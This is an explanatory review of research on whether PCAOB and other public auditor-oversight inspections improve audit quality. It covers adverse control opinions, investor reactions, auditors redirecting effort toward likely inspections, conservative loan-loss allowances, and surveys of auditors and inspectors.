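| Big Four firms | 2005 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected audits with a deficiency in the work on controls | Not available | 3.8% | 14.6% | 23.4% | 32.7% |
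| Control opinions that were adverse | 10.0% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| The same, at companies that later restated that year's accounts | 19.9% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 9.0% |

Insp's deficiency findings and adverse opinions both rose after 2010, but companies' controls might have been getting worse for unrelated reasons. DeFond and Lennox therefore compared audit firms, using 13,933 opinions on controls that 102 firms issued for the financial years 2010 to 2013. They tested whether a firm issued more adverse opinions after an inspection report criticised more of its work on controls. They adjusted for each firm's usual rate of adverse opinions and for yearly changes common to all firms.

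Firms responded to criticism. A client's predicted chance of getting an adverse opinion on its controls was 2.0% if its audit firm's report showed control deficiencies in 2.7% of inspected audits (the 10th percentile), and 5.2% if the report showed them in 38.5% (the 90th percentile). Criticism of other parts of the audit had no detectable effect on control opinions. Auditors therefore seem to have responded to the particular fault that inspectors found, rather than becoming stricter in general.

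Auditors could still have been handing out adverse opinions to please inspectors. DeFond and Lennox give several reasons to doubt this:

- None of the inspection reports criticised a firm for failing to issue an adverse opinion. The complaints concerned testing and evaluation.
- Firms that had issued more adverse opinions did not get better inspection results afterwards.
- Audit fees rose after critical reports, as they should if auditors were doing more work, although the rise was statistically significant only for the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year.
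- Adverse opinions became more common at companies that were misstating their accounts at the time, which presumably did have weak controls.

The last of these findings does not clearly show that auditors became better at telling misstating companies from others, because the increase at misstating companies was statistically indistinguishable from the increase at other companies. About 23% of the adverse opinions in the sample went to companies that later restated, compared with 9% of the clean opinions. The other 77% of adverse opinions went to companies that had not restated by May 2015. Many of those companies may have had real weaknesses that had not yet caused an error, but there is no way to confirm this from the data.

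The improvement was also incomplete. For 2013, the Big Four gave adverse opinions on controls to only 9% of the clients that later had to restate that year's accounts. This was more than double the share for 2010 but less than half the share for 2005, so inspectors seem to have reversed only part of the earlier decline.

The design compares heavily criticised audit firms with lightly criticised ones. If the second group also improved, perhaps after reading about the first, the estimated effect is too low. DeFond and Lennox (2017) kept the main conclusions in the published version. They could study internal control audits because each one ends with a published opinion, which is sometimes adverse. Most of the work that inspectors criticise, such as poor testing of an accounting estimate, leaves no public record, and DeFond and Lennox left open whether criticism improves that work too.

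One attempt to extend the approach to going-concern warnings found no significant change. Gramling and co-authors, whose 2011 study DeFond and Lennox summarise, tested whether small audit firms gave more of these warnings after inspectors had faulted their work in that area. But inspectors had identified such a fault in only 5 of 650 audits. DeFond and Lennox repeated the test on inspections from 2010 to 2013, which identified the fault in 5 of 2,226 audits, and also found no effect. With so few cases, a test would detect only a very large change. Firms also have little reason to change an area of their work that inspectors almost never criticise.

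### Whether investors trusted the accounts more

Gipper and colleagues measured something different, which was how far investors believed the accounts. Their measure was the earnings response coefficient, the size of the share-price reaction when profits beat or miss forecasts. In a simple model it depends on how much of the surprise investors take to be real:

price reaction = multiple × share of the surprise taken as real

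share taken as real = variation due to real performance ÷ (variation due to real performance + variation due to error and manipulation)

Better audits should reduce the error and manipulation, which raises the share that investors take as real.

The comparison relied on the timing of the first inspections. Inspectors did limited reviews of the Big Four in 2003 and began full annual inspections of the large firms in 2004. They spread the first inspections of smaller American firms over three years. Companies also close their books in different months, so they announced their first results after their auditor's first inspection at different times.

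For the large audit firms, the researchers compared 4,289 companies with American auditors to 579 foreign companies whose shares traded in the United States but whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. Before inspections, an earnings surprise of 1% moved the share price by 3.7% over three days. Afterwards it moved the price by about 4.4%, an increase of almost a fifth relative to the foreign companies. The change was not statistically significant just after inspectors finished their limited reviews in 2003, but grew after the first full inspections.

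Under the simple model above, a rise that large is possible only if investors had been discounting at least a sixth of the average surprise. That is plausible for the years just after Enron, but it also suggests that the same reform would have increased trust less in a calmer period.

Comparing American companies with foreign ones is risky because the scandals and the reforms affected American companies more. For clients of small audit firms, the researchers could compare American companies with each other, because some of these firms had their first inspection up to three years before others. In that comparison, the reaction to a 1% surprise rose by 28%, to about 4.7%, assuming the same starting point of 3.7%. The inspection dates overlapped very little with the start of the other reforms, so this comparison better separates the effect of inspection from theirs.

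It is also the smaller one, with 1,338 annual observations. When the researchers allowed for fixed differences between individual companies, the effect stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant. Only 581 of the observations came from companies that appeared both before and after their auditor's inspection, so this version of the test had little statistical power.

They also tested whether something other than inspection explained the result. If companies had been cleaning up their accounts in reaction to Enron, the effect should have been largest at Andersen's former clients, and it was not. If the new opinions on internal controls had caused it, the effect should have been larger at companies that received such an opinion, but it was smaller. Trading around the filing of annual reports also rose, by 14.6% in one version of the test.

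Gipper and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate inspection from the rest of the 2002 Act, and that the strength of the results depends partly on how they treat extreme observations. They compare inspection with the old system of peer review, so a thoroughly reformed peer review might have done as well. Brandon Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Christian Leuz an adviser to it, though the PCAOB did not fund the study.

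A stronger price reaction is evidence of what investors believe, and investors can't see audit files. They knew that Congress had created an inspector, and they could read its reports and the news coverage. Gipper and colleagues chose to study investors partly because auditors might respond to inspection with extra paperwork that investors don't value. But investors can't easily tell whether an auditor's extra hours went into paperwork or testing. If they assumed the hours were well spent, the price reaction would be stronger in both cases. Investors would presumably notice over many years if the accounts were no more reliable than before, but the main tests follow companies for only about two years after inspection.

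### Capital and clients after a published report

Companies can raise money more easily when investors trust their accounts. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) estimated that after an auditor received an inspection report without deficiencies, its clients outside the United States raised additional capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased their investment by 0.5% of assets. For a company with $1 billion of assets, that means $14 million more capital and $5 million more investment. The effects were larger at companies that were short of finance and in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors.

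Like Fung and colleagues, Shroff studied spillovers. In one draft of *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, the treated group is companies that American regulators do not supervise but whose auditors the PCAOB had inspected because of other clients, each matched with a comparison company. In another draft, Shroff (2015) dated any change in the quality of the accounts from the inspection, and any change in their credibility from the later publication of the report. This separates quality from credibility better than most of the research does, although investors may have heard about an inspection before its report came out.

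The estimates changed considerably between drafts. CAIA's *The Consequences of Auditing the Auditors* (2017) summarised a version in which companies raised extra capital worth 0.5% of assets on average, and 0.9% if the inspection report on their auditor listed no deficient audits. MIT Sloan, where Shroff teaches, reported that this version covered 35 countries from 2002 to 2014 and that 0.5% of assets was about a tenth of the external capital an average company raised. On the same base, the published figure of 1.4% would be more than a quarter, which is a very large response to a report on a company's auditor. The effect was positive in each version, but its exact size deserves little weight.

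Clean reports are also not assigned at random, since auditors that receive one were probably already doing better work, perhaps for better clients. The report may have shown lenders and shareholders which auditors were good without making any auditor better. That would still help a company trying to raise money, but the benefit would come from publishing the inspection results rather than from better audits.

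Inspection also benefited audit firms. *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) compared inspected and uninspected auditors in the same foreign countries. Inspected auditors gained 4% to 6% in market share, taken from competitors, after their inspection reports became public. These gains are relative, so a firm with 12% of its national market would end up with about 12.5% to 12.7%. Firms whose reports listed many deficient audits gained significantly less. In an earlier draft, which Audit Analytics summarised in *The PCAOB's Effect on Auditor Market Share*, heavily criticised firms gained nothing.

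This differs from the early American evidence, where Lennox and Pittman found no response to inspection reports. The difference may arise because every auditor of a listed company in the United States faces inspection, so being inspected does not set a firm apart. Abroad, an inspected firm could offer clients scrutiny that its local rivals lacked. The draft found larger gains in market share in more corrupt countries, which suggests that companies there valued this scrutiny most. But Shroff found stronger effects on financing in countries with little corruption and strong rule of law. A company in a corrupt country may have more to gain from a credible auditor, yet still struggle to find lenders who would respond to the auditor's credibility.

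Inspected auditors with American clients may have been growing for other reasons, perhaps because more companies wanted a firm from a global network. Comparing firms within one country removes national trends but does not rule out this explanation. Auditors gained less after critical reports, which is some evidence against it, because a general move towards global networks would not depend on how many deficient audits a report listed.

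### The 2007 order against Deloitte

The clearest case in which reputation and audit quality diverged involved a public punishment, the PCAOB's first disciplinary case against a Big Four firm, in December 2007. *PCAOB Censures Big Four Audit Firm for First Time* (Hamilton, 2007) reports that the PCAOB censured Deloitte and fined it $1 million, and that the firm agreed to change how it identified and handled concerns about its partners' performance. The PCAOB also barred the partner in charge of the audit from registered firms for at least two years. Neither Deloitte nor the partner admitted or denied the findings.

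Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015), in *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs*, compared Deloitte with the other three Big Four firms over the three years after the order. Deloitte became less able to keep clients and attract new ones, and its fees grew more slowly. These losses were a much stronger deterrent than a $1 million penalty could be to a firm of that size. But the usual measures showed little or no difference between Deloitte's audit quality and that of the other firms, before or after the order.

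The order may have had no effect on Deloitte's audits. Or it may have frightened all four firms into improving, in which case a comparison between them would show no effect. Because only one firm was punished, anything else that happened to Deloitte in those years could also distort the result. If the firm's problems were confined to a few partners, measures averaged over thousands of companies would barely reflect them.

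Still, clients reacted to the order even though researchers could not detect that Deloitte's audits were worse than other firms'. Gains in market share or capital are therefore poor evidence that audits improved. Companies and investors can reward an inspected auditor, or abandon a punished one, because of what the regulator announced.

### Evidence from other regulators

Nearly all of this research concerns the PCAOB, and most of it covers the first decade or so of inspections. *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2025) is the main recent addition. It uses two decades of data from many countries to examine whether the favourable American results hold in other countries that created a public regulator for auditors.

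The University of Amsterdam's *How jurisdictions oversee auditors* (2026) reports less favourable results than the earlier studies. It found some evidence that a new regulator can improve audits, especially if the regulator has certain design features, but the result depended on the measure of audit quality and the statistical method. It also found suggestive but mixed links between audit quality and both how strongly regulators enforce their rules and whether they disclose their findings.

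Timing is the main difficulty in such a study. Carson and colleagues found that countries with stronger institutions, civil law traditions and more media attention to audit quality set up regulators sooner, and audits in those countries might have improved anyway. A national regulator also usually changes the rules for a country's whole listed market at once, so there is no domestic comparison group. The weaker results could therefore mean that other regulators achieve less than the PCAOB, or that their effect is harder to isolate.

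There is some evidence that regulators differ. *Understanding and evaluating non-US audit regulators* examines Canadian audits that both the PCAOB and the Canadian Public Accountability Board inspect. It reports that the Canadian inspectors found significantly fewer deficient audits, and fewer problem areas, at Canada's Big Four firms. The paper sets out to test whether the Canadian board is too close to the large firms it oversees, but the Americans may instead be too severe. Either way, results from one regulator's inspections may not carry over to another's.

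There is little causal evidence on whether FRC inspections improved audits in Britain. The FRC's grades for individual audits are confidential, so outside researchers can't follow what happened to a company's accounts after its audit received a poor grade. The FRC's predecessor unit began work in 2004, just before listed British groups switched to international accounting standards in 2005, which changed many of the figures researchers would use. Inspectors also concentrated on the most prominent companies from the start, and smaller companies make a poor comparison group.

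The FRC's 2026 changes could provide a better test, since some firms will face lighter inspection than others. But the firms that get lighter inspection will be those that already do well, so researchers would have to separate its effect from the reasons the FRC chose them. This would be easier if the FRC decided at random which of two equally good firms got lighter inspection first.

Hanlon and Shroff argue in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* that the weight of the evidence, most of it about the PCAOB, shows that inspections improve audits. This is a fair reading of the direction of the effect, but its size remains uncertain. The strongest support comes from the spillovers that Fung and colleagues found and the targeted response that DeFond and Lennox found, because a general rise in confidence would explain neither. The evidence that investors and clients valued inspection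 is more precise than the evidence that auditors missed fewer errors.

### Measures from outside the audit file

All these researchers needed a measure of success that did not come from the inspectors. DeFond and Lennox could compare opinions on controls with accounts that companies later corrected. Researchers take abnormal accruals seriously partly because such accruals have tended to be high at companies later caught misreporting. Researchers can check a going-concern warning against whether the company failed. Gipper and colleagues needed share prices and analysts' forecasts, and Shroff needed companies that were raising money from outsiders.

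Even these crude measures exist only because some wrong accounts eventually come to light and investors act on accounts in the meantime. If neither happened, researchers could still count the deficiencies inspectors found and the ones firms fixed, but they couldn't tell whether auditors' opinions had become more reliable.

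## How audit teams changed their work after inspections

Published inspection reports don't name the companies whose audits were inspected, so most researchers can only compare whole audit firms or countries. A researcher needs the PCAOB's confidential records to follow one audit before and after an inspection. The PCAOB shares these with its own economists and with academics it appoints as research fellows.

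Fellowship applicants must explain how their research serves the PCAOB's mission, list the data they need and disclose conflicts of interest. The Board approves each fellow's topic. The PCAOB later checks that the finished paper matches the proposal, but it does not evaluate the paper's conclusions.

Few people have done this research. The PCAOB's *Publications and Working Papers* lists twelve published papers by fellows and staff, and Daniel Aobdia is an author of six of them. He also compared inspectors' judgements with academic proxies. Researchers without access to the PCAOB's data can't rerun the analyses.

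### More hours after a finding

Aobdia (2018), in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, followed audits that inspectors had reviewed. He had inspection data for 2003 to 2013, including client names. He also had the hours that each grade of staff worked at the eight largest firms from 2008 to 2013. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) reports that the PCAOB checked his work for confidential details but could not stop him from publishing his results.

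After inspectors reported a deficiency in an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the next year, compared with clients whose audits inspectors had not read. Partners' hours rose by 20%. Two years later, the client was less likely to restate its accounts.

Some firms had complained that inspectors' findings were about documentation or reasonable differences of judgement. Aobdia replies that partners would not spend so much time fixing paperwork. Suppose an audit takes 10,000 hours, 500 of them from partners. The firm would add 900 hours, about 100 of them from partners, which is roughly twice their usual share. This supports Aobdia, though partners also write and review memos, and the hours don't show how they spent the time. The drop in restatements is better evidence because it comes from outside the audit file.

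Some of the improvement might have happened without the inspection. Inspectors are more likely to find a deficiency in a year when a team was short of staff or made an unusual mistake, and the next year would probably go better anyway.

That explanation works less well for audits that inspectors had not reviewed. Aobdia found that hours also rose on these audits if they shared a partner or an office with an audit that had received a finding. Quality improved most when inspectors had also criticized the firm's quality control system, perhaps because the firm then fixed something that affected all its audits.

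The effects of punishment can spread in a similar way. *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) summarises a study by Lamoreaux and co-authors of what happened after the PCAOB took enforcement action against an office. At large firms, the other offices improved their audits. Small firms' offices reacted when the PCAOB punished a local competitor.

At bigger firms, a finding also made the client more likely to change auditor and the firm more likely to drop a difficult client. Aobdia saw no such pattern at smaller firms. Lennox and Pittman had found that published reports barely affected firms' market shares, but a company can't learn from those reports whether its own audit failed. Many companies find out from their auditor, often because the contract requires the auditor to tell them.

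### Less effort after a clean inspection

When inspectors read an audit and reported no deficiency, its quality fell the next year and audit hours fell the year after that. Aobdia suggests that teams relax because a clean result makes another inspection less likely the following year. They may also conclude that they had been doing more than the standard requires. He describes audits as moving towards the level at which inspectors stop reporting deficiencies, from both above and below.

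The order of events doesn't quite fit this account, since quality fell before hours did. Teams may have first become less demanding with the client in ways that hours don't measure. Or inspectors may have seen some audits in an unusually good year, which would make the next year look like a decline. But chance alone would not explain why firms that specialised in the client's industry did not cut back after a clean result. Aobdia thinks they didn't because their clients pay for better work than the minimum.

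Aobdia believes that the overall effect of inspections is positive, partly because the decline affected few audits, but the direct improvement also affected few. Inspectors read about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year at each of the largest firms, and 72% of all inspected audits passed. If that rate applied to one large firm, 14 audits would gain hours and 36 would be at risk of losing them. If all audits were the same size, an average cut of 3.5% in the 36 would cancel a 9% rise in the 14. The overall effect therefore depends on the other 950 audits. If the findings led to 1% more work on 200 of them, that would add more hours than the 9% rise in the 14.

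Liu and Matsuno have proposed a way to measure how much auditors care about their record. In their model, the chance of a reported deficiency is:

chance of a reported deficiency = intensity of monitoring × chance that the work is deficient

Inspectors monitor a firm more closely after a bad result. Suppose they catch 50% of deficient work at a firm with a clean record and 80% at a firm with a poor one, and that high effort cuts the chance of deficient work from 40% to 20%. High effort then lowers the chance of a reported deficiency by 10 percentage points at the first firm and 16 at the second. If a finding costs $100,000 and high effort costs $12,000, high effort immediately pays for itself only at the firm with the poor record.

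The firm with the clean record also has a reason to protect it, because a finding would bring closer scrutiny the next year. Liu and Matsuno's February 2026 paper proposes a method for separating this motive from the fear of an immediate finding, but does not yet report estimates. If the motive is strong, the PCAOB could get more effort by increasing the difference in scrutiny between good and bad records, but if it is weak, doing so would mainly encourage firms with clean records to relax.

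### Partners who knew which audit their firm would review

Large audit firms also run their own inspections, in which colleagues from elsewhere in the firm review finished audits. Aobdia and Petacchi studied these inspections in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* (2022), using proprietary PCAOB data. They found that partners could often predict when the firm would review them and which of their audits it would choose.

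Teams put extra effort into the audit that the firm later selected, which suggests they expected the selection. After a good rating, effort fell back to its earlier level, and after a bad one it rose. The extra effort could also arise if firms choose audits in years when the client is unusually complicated, but that alone would not explain why the next year's effort depended on the rating.

The extra effort made a good rating more likely, so the ratings made the partner's other audits look better than they were. Suppose a partner leads four audits a year and the firm reviews one of the twelve she completes over three years. Each audit normally has a 30% chance of a bad rating, but only 10% if she has prepared it for review. If she can predict which audit the firm will review, the firm will see a failure rate of 10%, while the true average over her twelve audits is about 28%.

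In any review that relies on a sample, the sample represents the rest of the work only if the people under review can't tell what will be in it or can't act on what they know. Reading more files would not correct the error in this example if the partner could still predict which ones inspectors would choose.

Aobdia and Petacchi's conclusions about the value of the extra effort changed between drafts. In one working paper, *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, they found no change in audit fees or the quality of the accounts, and suggested that teams had merely become less efficient. In another version, they found that the accounts improved only if the firm's inspection programme was effective. They thought the extra effort under weak programmes probably involved "excessive documentation".

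The published paper reports that the accounts improved somewhat in the year of the review, which suggests that the prospect of a review stopped some teams from cutting corners. It also reports that the extra work after a bad rating improved the client's accounts, provided the PCAOB had not found the firm's inspection programme deficient. The shift in effort appears in every version of the paper and deserves more confidence than the effect on the accounts.

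The regulators plan to rely more on firms' own quality controls, and PCAOB staff have suggested repeating some of a firm's internal tests. This would show whether the firm graded a file correctly, but if the file was specially prepared, regulators would still learn little about the firm's other files from a correct grade.

### Predicting the PCAOB's choices from public data

The PCAOB doesn't reveal how it picks audits to inspect, but outsiders can partly work it out. In *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, Aobdia, Li, Ramesh and Shen used the SEC's logs of who opened companies' filings on its website between 2007 and 2016. They identified the PCAOB's computer addresses in the logs and could then see which companies its staff were reading about.

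George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025) checks whether these searches were connected to inspections by looking at audit firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years. It reports that searches for these firms' clients were 61% to 132% higher in inspection years. The researchers also identified 40 KPMG clients on the PCAOB's list from transcripts of a criminal trial over leaked inspection plans.

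They then built a model to predict inspections of Big Four audits from public information alone. Inspectors may choose as few as 2% of audits at the annually inspected firms, but they read the audits of the very largest companies almost every year. A recent restatement, a new auditor or the departure of the finance chief also made an inspection more likely.

The *Internet Appendix* reports a score of 0.961 for the model on the sample of KPMG audits from 2016. This is the chance that the model ranks a random inspected audit above a random uninspected one, so guessing would score 0.5. Christensen, Newton and Wilkins built an earlier model with one firm's data that scored 0.78, but the two scores aren't directly comparable.

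Suppose inspectors choose 50 of a firm's 1,000 audits, and the model's ratings of the chosen and unchosen audits follow bell curves of equal width. If the model's overall score were 0.961, a watch list that wrongly included 5% of the unchosen audits would also include about 40 of the 50 chosen ones. At a score of 0.78, it would include about 15. The higher score was measured on the same data the researchers used to estimate the model, so it probably overstates how well the model would predict new inspections.

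The earlier model also included the audit's own history, and an audit that the PCAOB had already inspected was less likely to be inspected again. This supports Aobdia's explanation of why teams relax after a clean result. A partner knows that history and much else that an academic can't see. The PCAOB has tried to make its selections harder to predict. Its *Staff Preview 2022 Inspection Observations* describes "an element of selection unpredictability" in that year's programme.

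### Moving effort to where inspectors look

Christensen, Newton and Wilkins (2024), in *Costs and Benefits of a Risk-Based PCAOB Inspection Regime*, tested whether auditors act on the likelihood of inspection. They used a model that predicts inspection risk and more than 20,000 annual observations of companies from 2010 to 2019. According to the University of Kansas' *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model* (2024), auditors were more likely to report material weaknesses in controls at clients with a high predicted risk of inspection, and slower to accept that these clients had fixed old weaknesses. These clients also restated their financial statements less often afterwards.

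Small offices have fewer staff to move around, and their clients with a low risk of inspection got worse audits when other clients needed more attention. This resembles the effort model's rigid-budget case, in which inspection moves hours without adding any.

Audits that attract inspectors also tend to have a higher risk of error, so auditors might have been responding only to that risk. Christensen and colleagues ran several tests and concluded that auditors also responded separately to the risk of inspection.

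Wilkins thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and questions the PCAOB's decision in 2020 to choose more audits at random. Aobdia recommends more unpredictability to keep teams from relaxing. They disagree partly over whether inspectors' usual targets are the audits that most need extra work. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* gives a reason to doubt that they are, because the inspections its model predicted had no association with future restatements. But this result is consistent with both views, since auditors who expect inspectors could be working harder on risky audits and bringing restatements down to a normal level.

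Auditors also move hours between parts of one audit. In *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions*, Detzen, Gold and Wright asked 182 experienced auditors to plan their hours, and varied how likely inspectors were to read the work on a particular account. When inspection was more likely, auditors planned more hours for that account and took hours from the others, even ones with a high risk of misstatement.

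Moving hours this way could leave more errors undetected. Suppose one account has a 2% chance of containing a material error and another has a 10% chance, and fifty hours of testing would catch an extra quarter of the errors in either. Moving those hours from the second account to the first would catch 0.5 more errors per 100 audits in the first but miss 2.5 more in the second. The experiment shows cause and effect more clearly than the data on real clients, because the researchers controlled the inspection risk. But the participants only planned hours on paper, and a real team could ask for a bigger budget.

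*Spillover Effects of Auditor Regulation* hypothesizes that inspections also affect clients' tax planning, because auditors turned their attention to subjects that interested the PCAOB. A former Big Four partner told the researchers that better procedures, documentation and training probably had benefits beyond the audit. That mechanism is plausible, but one partner's opinion can't establish that companies' tax accounts became more accurate.

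### Cautious estimates of bad loans

Banks set aside an allowance for loans they don't expect borrowers to repay. A larger allowance reduces the bank's reported profit, so accountants call it more conservative. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?*, Stuber and Hogan (2021) found that when PCAOB inspectors identified more deficiencies in auditors' work on these allowances, the allowances at public companies became more conservative and less accurate. They found no evidence of any response at private companies, whose audits the PCAOB doesn't inspect.

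An auditor who expects an inspection may prefer a cautious number because the penalties for being wrong are uneven. Suppose a bank's losses could be anywhere from $40 million to $60 million, with every figure equally likely. The most accurate allowance is $50 million, which misses by $5 million on average. But suppose that each million of shortfall costs the auditor four times as much as each million of excess, because inspectors and investors seldom complain that a bank saved too much. The allowance that minimises the auditor's expected cost satisfies:

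chance that losses stay below the allowance = cost of a shortfall ÷ (cost of a shortfall + cost of an excess) = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%

That gives an allowance of $56 million. The average miss rises to $6.8 million, and the bank reports $6 million less profit before tax than it would with the accurate figure.

Pressure over documentation could have the same effect. After PCAOB staff again reported many deficiencies in this area, the American Bankers Association predicted that auditors would demand stricter and more detailed support, according to ABA Banking Journal's *PCAOB* (2021). A bank that can't produce the evidence for a low allowance may find it easier to accept a higher one.

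Correcting allowances that had been too low would also have made them more conservative, but it should have made them more accurate too. The contrast with private banks suggests that auditors were reacting to the threat of inspection and had not found a generally better way to estimate losses. This comparison is less conclusive, though, because private banks may differ from public ones in other ways.

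A follow-up, *Auditor Scrutiny of Loan Loss Estimates and Bank Lending* (Ege, Nicoletti and Stuber, 2025), used the same kind of findings to see which loans were affected. It found that closer scrutiny was associated with larger allowances for residential mortgages and consumer loans, which resemble one another, but not for loans that vary more. Auditors can check an estimate for thousands of similar loans against past losses, while an unusual loan requires more judgement about the borrower.

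In *Do Investors Perceive Improvements in Fair Value Accounting for Investment Assets*, Dee, Gunny and Strawser found a similar division when inspectors criticised audits of investments. They used share prices to infer investors' confidence, which rose for "level 2" assets, which companies value using observable market data, but not for "level 3" assets, whose values depend on the company's own assumptions. Criticism seems to have more effect where auditors have outside figures to check against.

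### Who paid for the extra work

Aobdia found that audit hours rose after an inspection finding but fees did not. With 9% more hours for the same fee, a firm earns about 8% less per hour, so it must accept a lower profit or save time on other work.

Other studies of fees have conflicting results. Acito and co-authors found no change in Big Four fees after inspection reports, according to *PCAOB inspection deficiencies and audit fees* (Alam, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). DeFond and Lennox found higher fees after criticism of firms' work on internal controls. Alam and colleagues also cite Vanstraelen and Zou, who found that small firms with quality control criticisms charged more only if they fixed the problems.

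Alam and colleagues suggest that the effect on fees depends on the type of deficiency. Fees rose after inspectors found that a firm had broken auditing standards, and fell after they found that it had missed a client's breach of accounting rules. They think firms charge for the extra testing in the first case and offer discounts to keep embarrassed clients in the second. This could help explain the conflicting results, because a study that combines the two types would average a rise with a fall.

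*The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* reports that, among small and midsize audit firms, those the PCAOB inspects every year charge higher fees and do better audits than those it inspects every three years. But the annually inspected firms have more listed clients, so the difference could come from their size or the companies they attract.

### Learning from inspectors or managing them

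Firms may have learned from inspectors and spread better methods, or they may have tried to lower the chance that inspectors would find a deficiency. Several of the results fit one explanation better than the other.

| Result | If firms learned better methods | If firms managed inspection risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer restatements after a finding | Expected | Possible, if the safest response is a better audit |
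| More hours on other audits by the same partner or office | Expected | Also expected, since inspectors may choose those audits next |
| Less effort after a clean inspection | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Extra effort on the audit the firm will review | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Cautious, less accurate allowances at public banks only | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Better audits of foreign companies outside the PCAOB's reach | Expected | Hard to explain |

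Learning and risk management can both explain the same firm's behaviour, since auditing well is one way to avoid findings. The two explanations differ in what they imply for work that inspectors are unlikely to see. The American evidence on such work mostly favours risk management. Allowances at private banks did not respond to inspections, and auditors gave less time to accounts and clients that inspectors were likely to ignore. The main evidence for learning comes from Fung and colleagues, who found better audits at foreign companies that the PCAOB had no power to inspect.

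Timing may explain much of this conflict. Fung and colleagues studied the first PCAOB inspection of foreign firms. Some of these firms may have lacked basic procedures, which they could then adopt for every client. The largest American firms had been inspected every year since 2004, so by the 2010s they had probably already made the easy improvements. They also had years to learn what inspectors look for.

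## What auditors report and what enforcement cases reveal

Audit teams react to inspectors, but data on their hours and fees can't show whether they were trying to audit better or to avoid a finding. Several researchers have therefore asked auditors and inspectors directly. Enforcement cases also show that some auditors have tampered with the records inspectors read, something few people would admit in an interview.

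### Auditors' accounts of American inspections

For *US Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process*, Johnson, Keune and Winchel (2019) interviewed 20 experienced auditors. The auditors said that wanting a clean inspection report had substantially changed their procedures and their firms' quality control. They also questioned parts of the inspection process and what inspectors expected of them. Johnson and colleagues concluded that auditors comply because they fear enforcement rather than because they share the PCAOB's view of a good audit.

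This conclusion draws on the "slippery slope" framework, which researchers first developed to explain why people pay tax. It holds that people obey an authority either because they trust it or because it can punish them. Fear of the regulator gives auditors a reason to comply where a breach would show, while trust should lead them to follow its standards even in work that no inspector will read.

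Some of the auditors also said they weighed the costs of complying against the benefits. For example, a team that sees no other value in a requirement would comply if the work cost $10,000 in staff time and spared it an expected penalty of $12,000, but would risk the penalty if new demands raised the cost to $15,000. Johnson and colleagues warn that rising costs could weaken the PCAOB's influence over auditors in this way.

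Dowling, Knechel and Moroney (2018), in *Public Oversight of Audit Firms*, used the same framework and interviewed regulators as well as audit partners. The partners felt the regulator had become more coercive and less collaborative, and that this had hindered trust. Firms had responded by making their compliance easier to see, for example by requiring more checklists. Some partners worried that firms were adapting their audits to lower the risk of a bad inspection, which does not necessarily improve the audits. The effort model also predicts this shift towards checkable work.

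The broadest of these studies, *PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019), draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews collected between 2012 and 2017 from auditors of different ranks and firms. The respondents described the inspector as prosecutor, judge and jury. They thought inspections had improved audits, but also described "functionally stupid" habits, such as excessive documentation and ticking boxes instead of thinking critically.

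Some respondents feared that auditors were becoming worse accountants. An auditor may know how to document a test of a client's procedure for approving sales contracts, yet fail to notice that the client has booked the revenue in the wrong year. Westermann and colleagues also found that inspectors judge work against the auditing standards, while auditors think in terms of their firm's own method. A team can therefore follow its manual closely and still be surprised by an inspection finding. Some respondents thought the stress of inspections, on top of tight budgets, would make it harder to recruit and keep good people.

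Robert Conway, a retired Big Four partner who once led a PCAOB regional office, makes a related complaint in Going Concern's *The Truth About Public Accounting, Part III*. One partner told him that five inspectors had spent three weeks on the audit of a company with complex accounting and had asked only about internal controls. Conway also counted the restatements that resulted from PCAOB inspections of Big Four audits. He found 14 in the inspection years 2012 to 2015 and three in 2016 to 2019, although inspectors reviewed about the same number of audits in each period.

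Restatements across the market fell by 29% over the same years. At that rate, the 14 would have fallen to about ten. Chance alone would produce a drop to three or fewer about 4% of the time, so something else probably contributed. Conway suspects inspectors were neglecting the accounting, but the count would also have fallen if Big Four auditors had started catching more errors themselves.

### Inspectors' accounts from 20 countries

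*Insights into auditor public oversight boards* (Hanlon and Shroff) reports a survey of 170 inspectors, about 27% of the inspection staff at public regulators in 20 countries. Of these, 78% said that auditors frequently or very frequently changed their general procedures after an inspection, and 69% said the same about quality control systems. A smaller share, 46%, reported frequent changes in a firm's culture or in the example its leaders set.

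| Auditors' response to inspectors' feedback | Inspectors who saw it frequently or very frequently |
|---|---|
| More documentation | 86% |
| Firm-wide training | 83% |
| More testing | 64% |
| Closer scrutiny of managers' estimates | 64% |
| Changes to the firm's own reviews of audit quality | 62% |
| Removing weaker partners from audits of public companies | 39% |
| Changes to controls over independence | 38% |
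| Changes to partners' pay | 30% |

Inspectors most often reported seeing extra documentation, which is also the auditors' main complaint. They saw it more often than extra testing, as we would expect if some firms were improving the record more than the work. But a firm that does more testing also has to document it, so the 22-point gap doesn't show how much of the new paperwork was empty.

Hanlon and Shroff compared the survey answers with companies' abnormal accruals. Accruals improved more after inspections began in countries where inspectors reported more documentation, training, testing, scrutiny of estimates or removals of partners. This suggests that the inspectors were describing real changes. The comparison is much weaker evidence that documentation itself helps, because it covers only 20 regulators and firms that document more may also test more.

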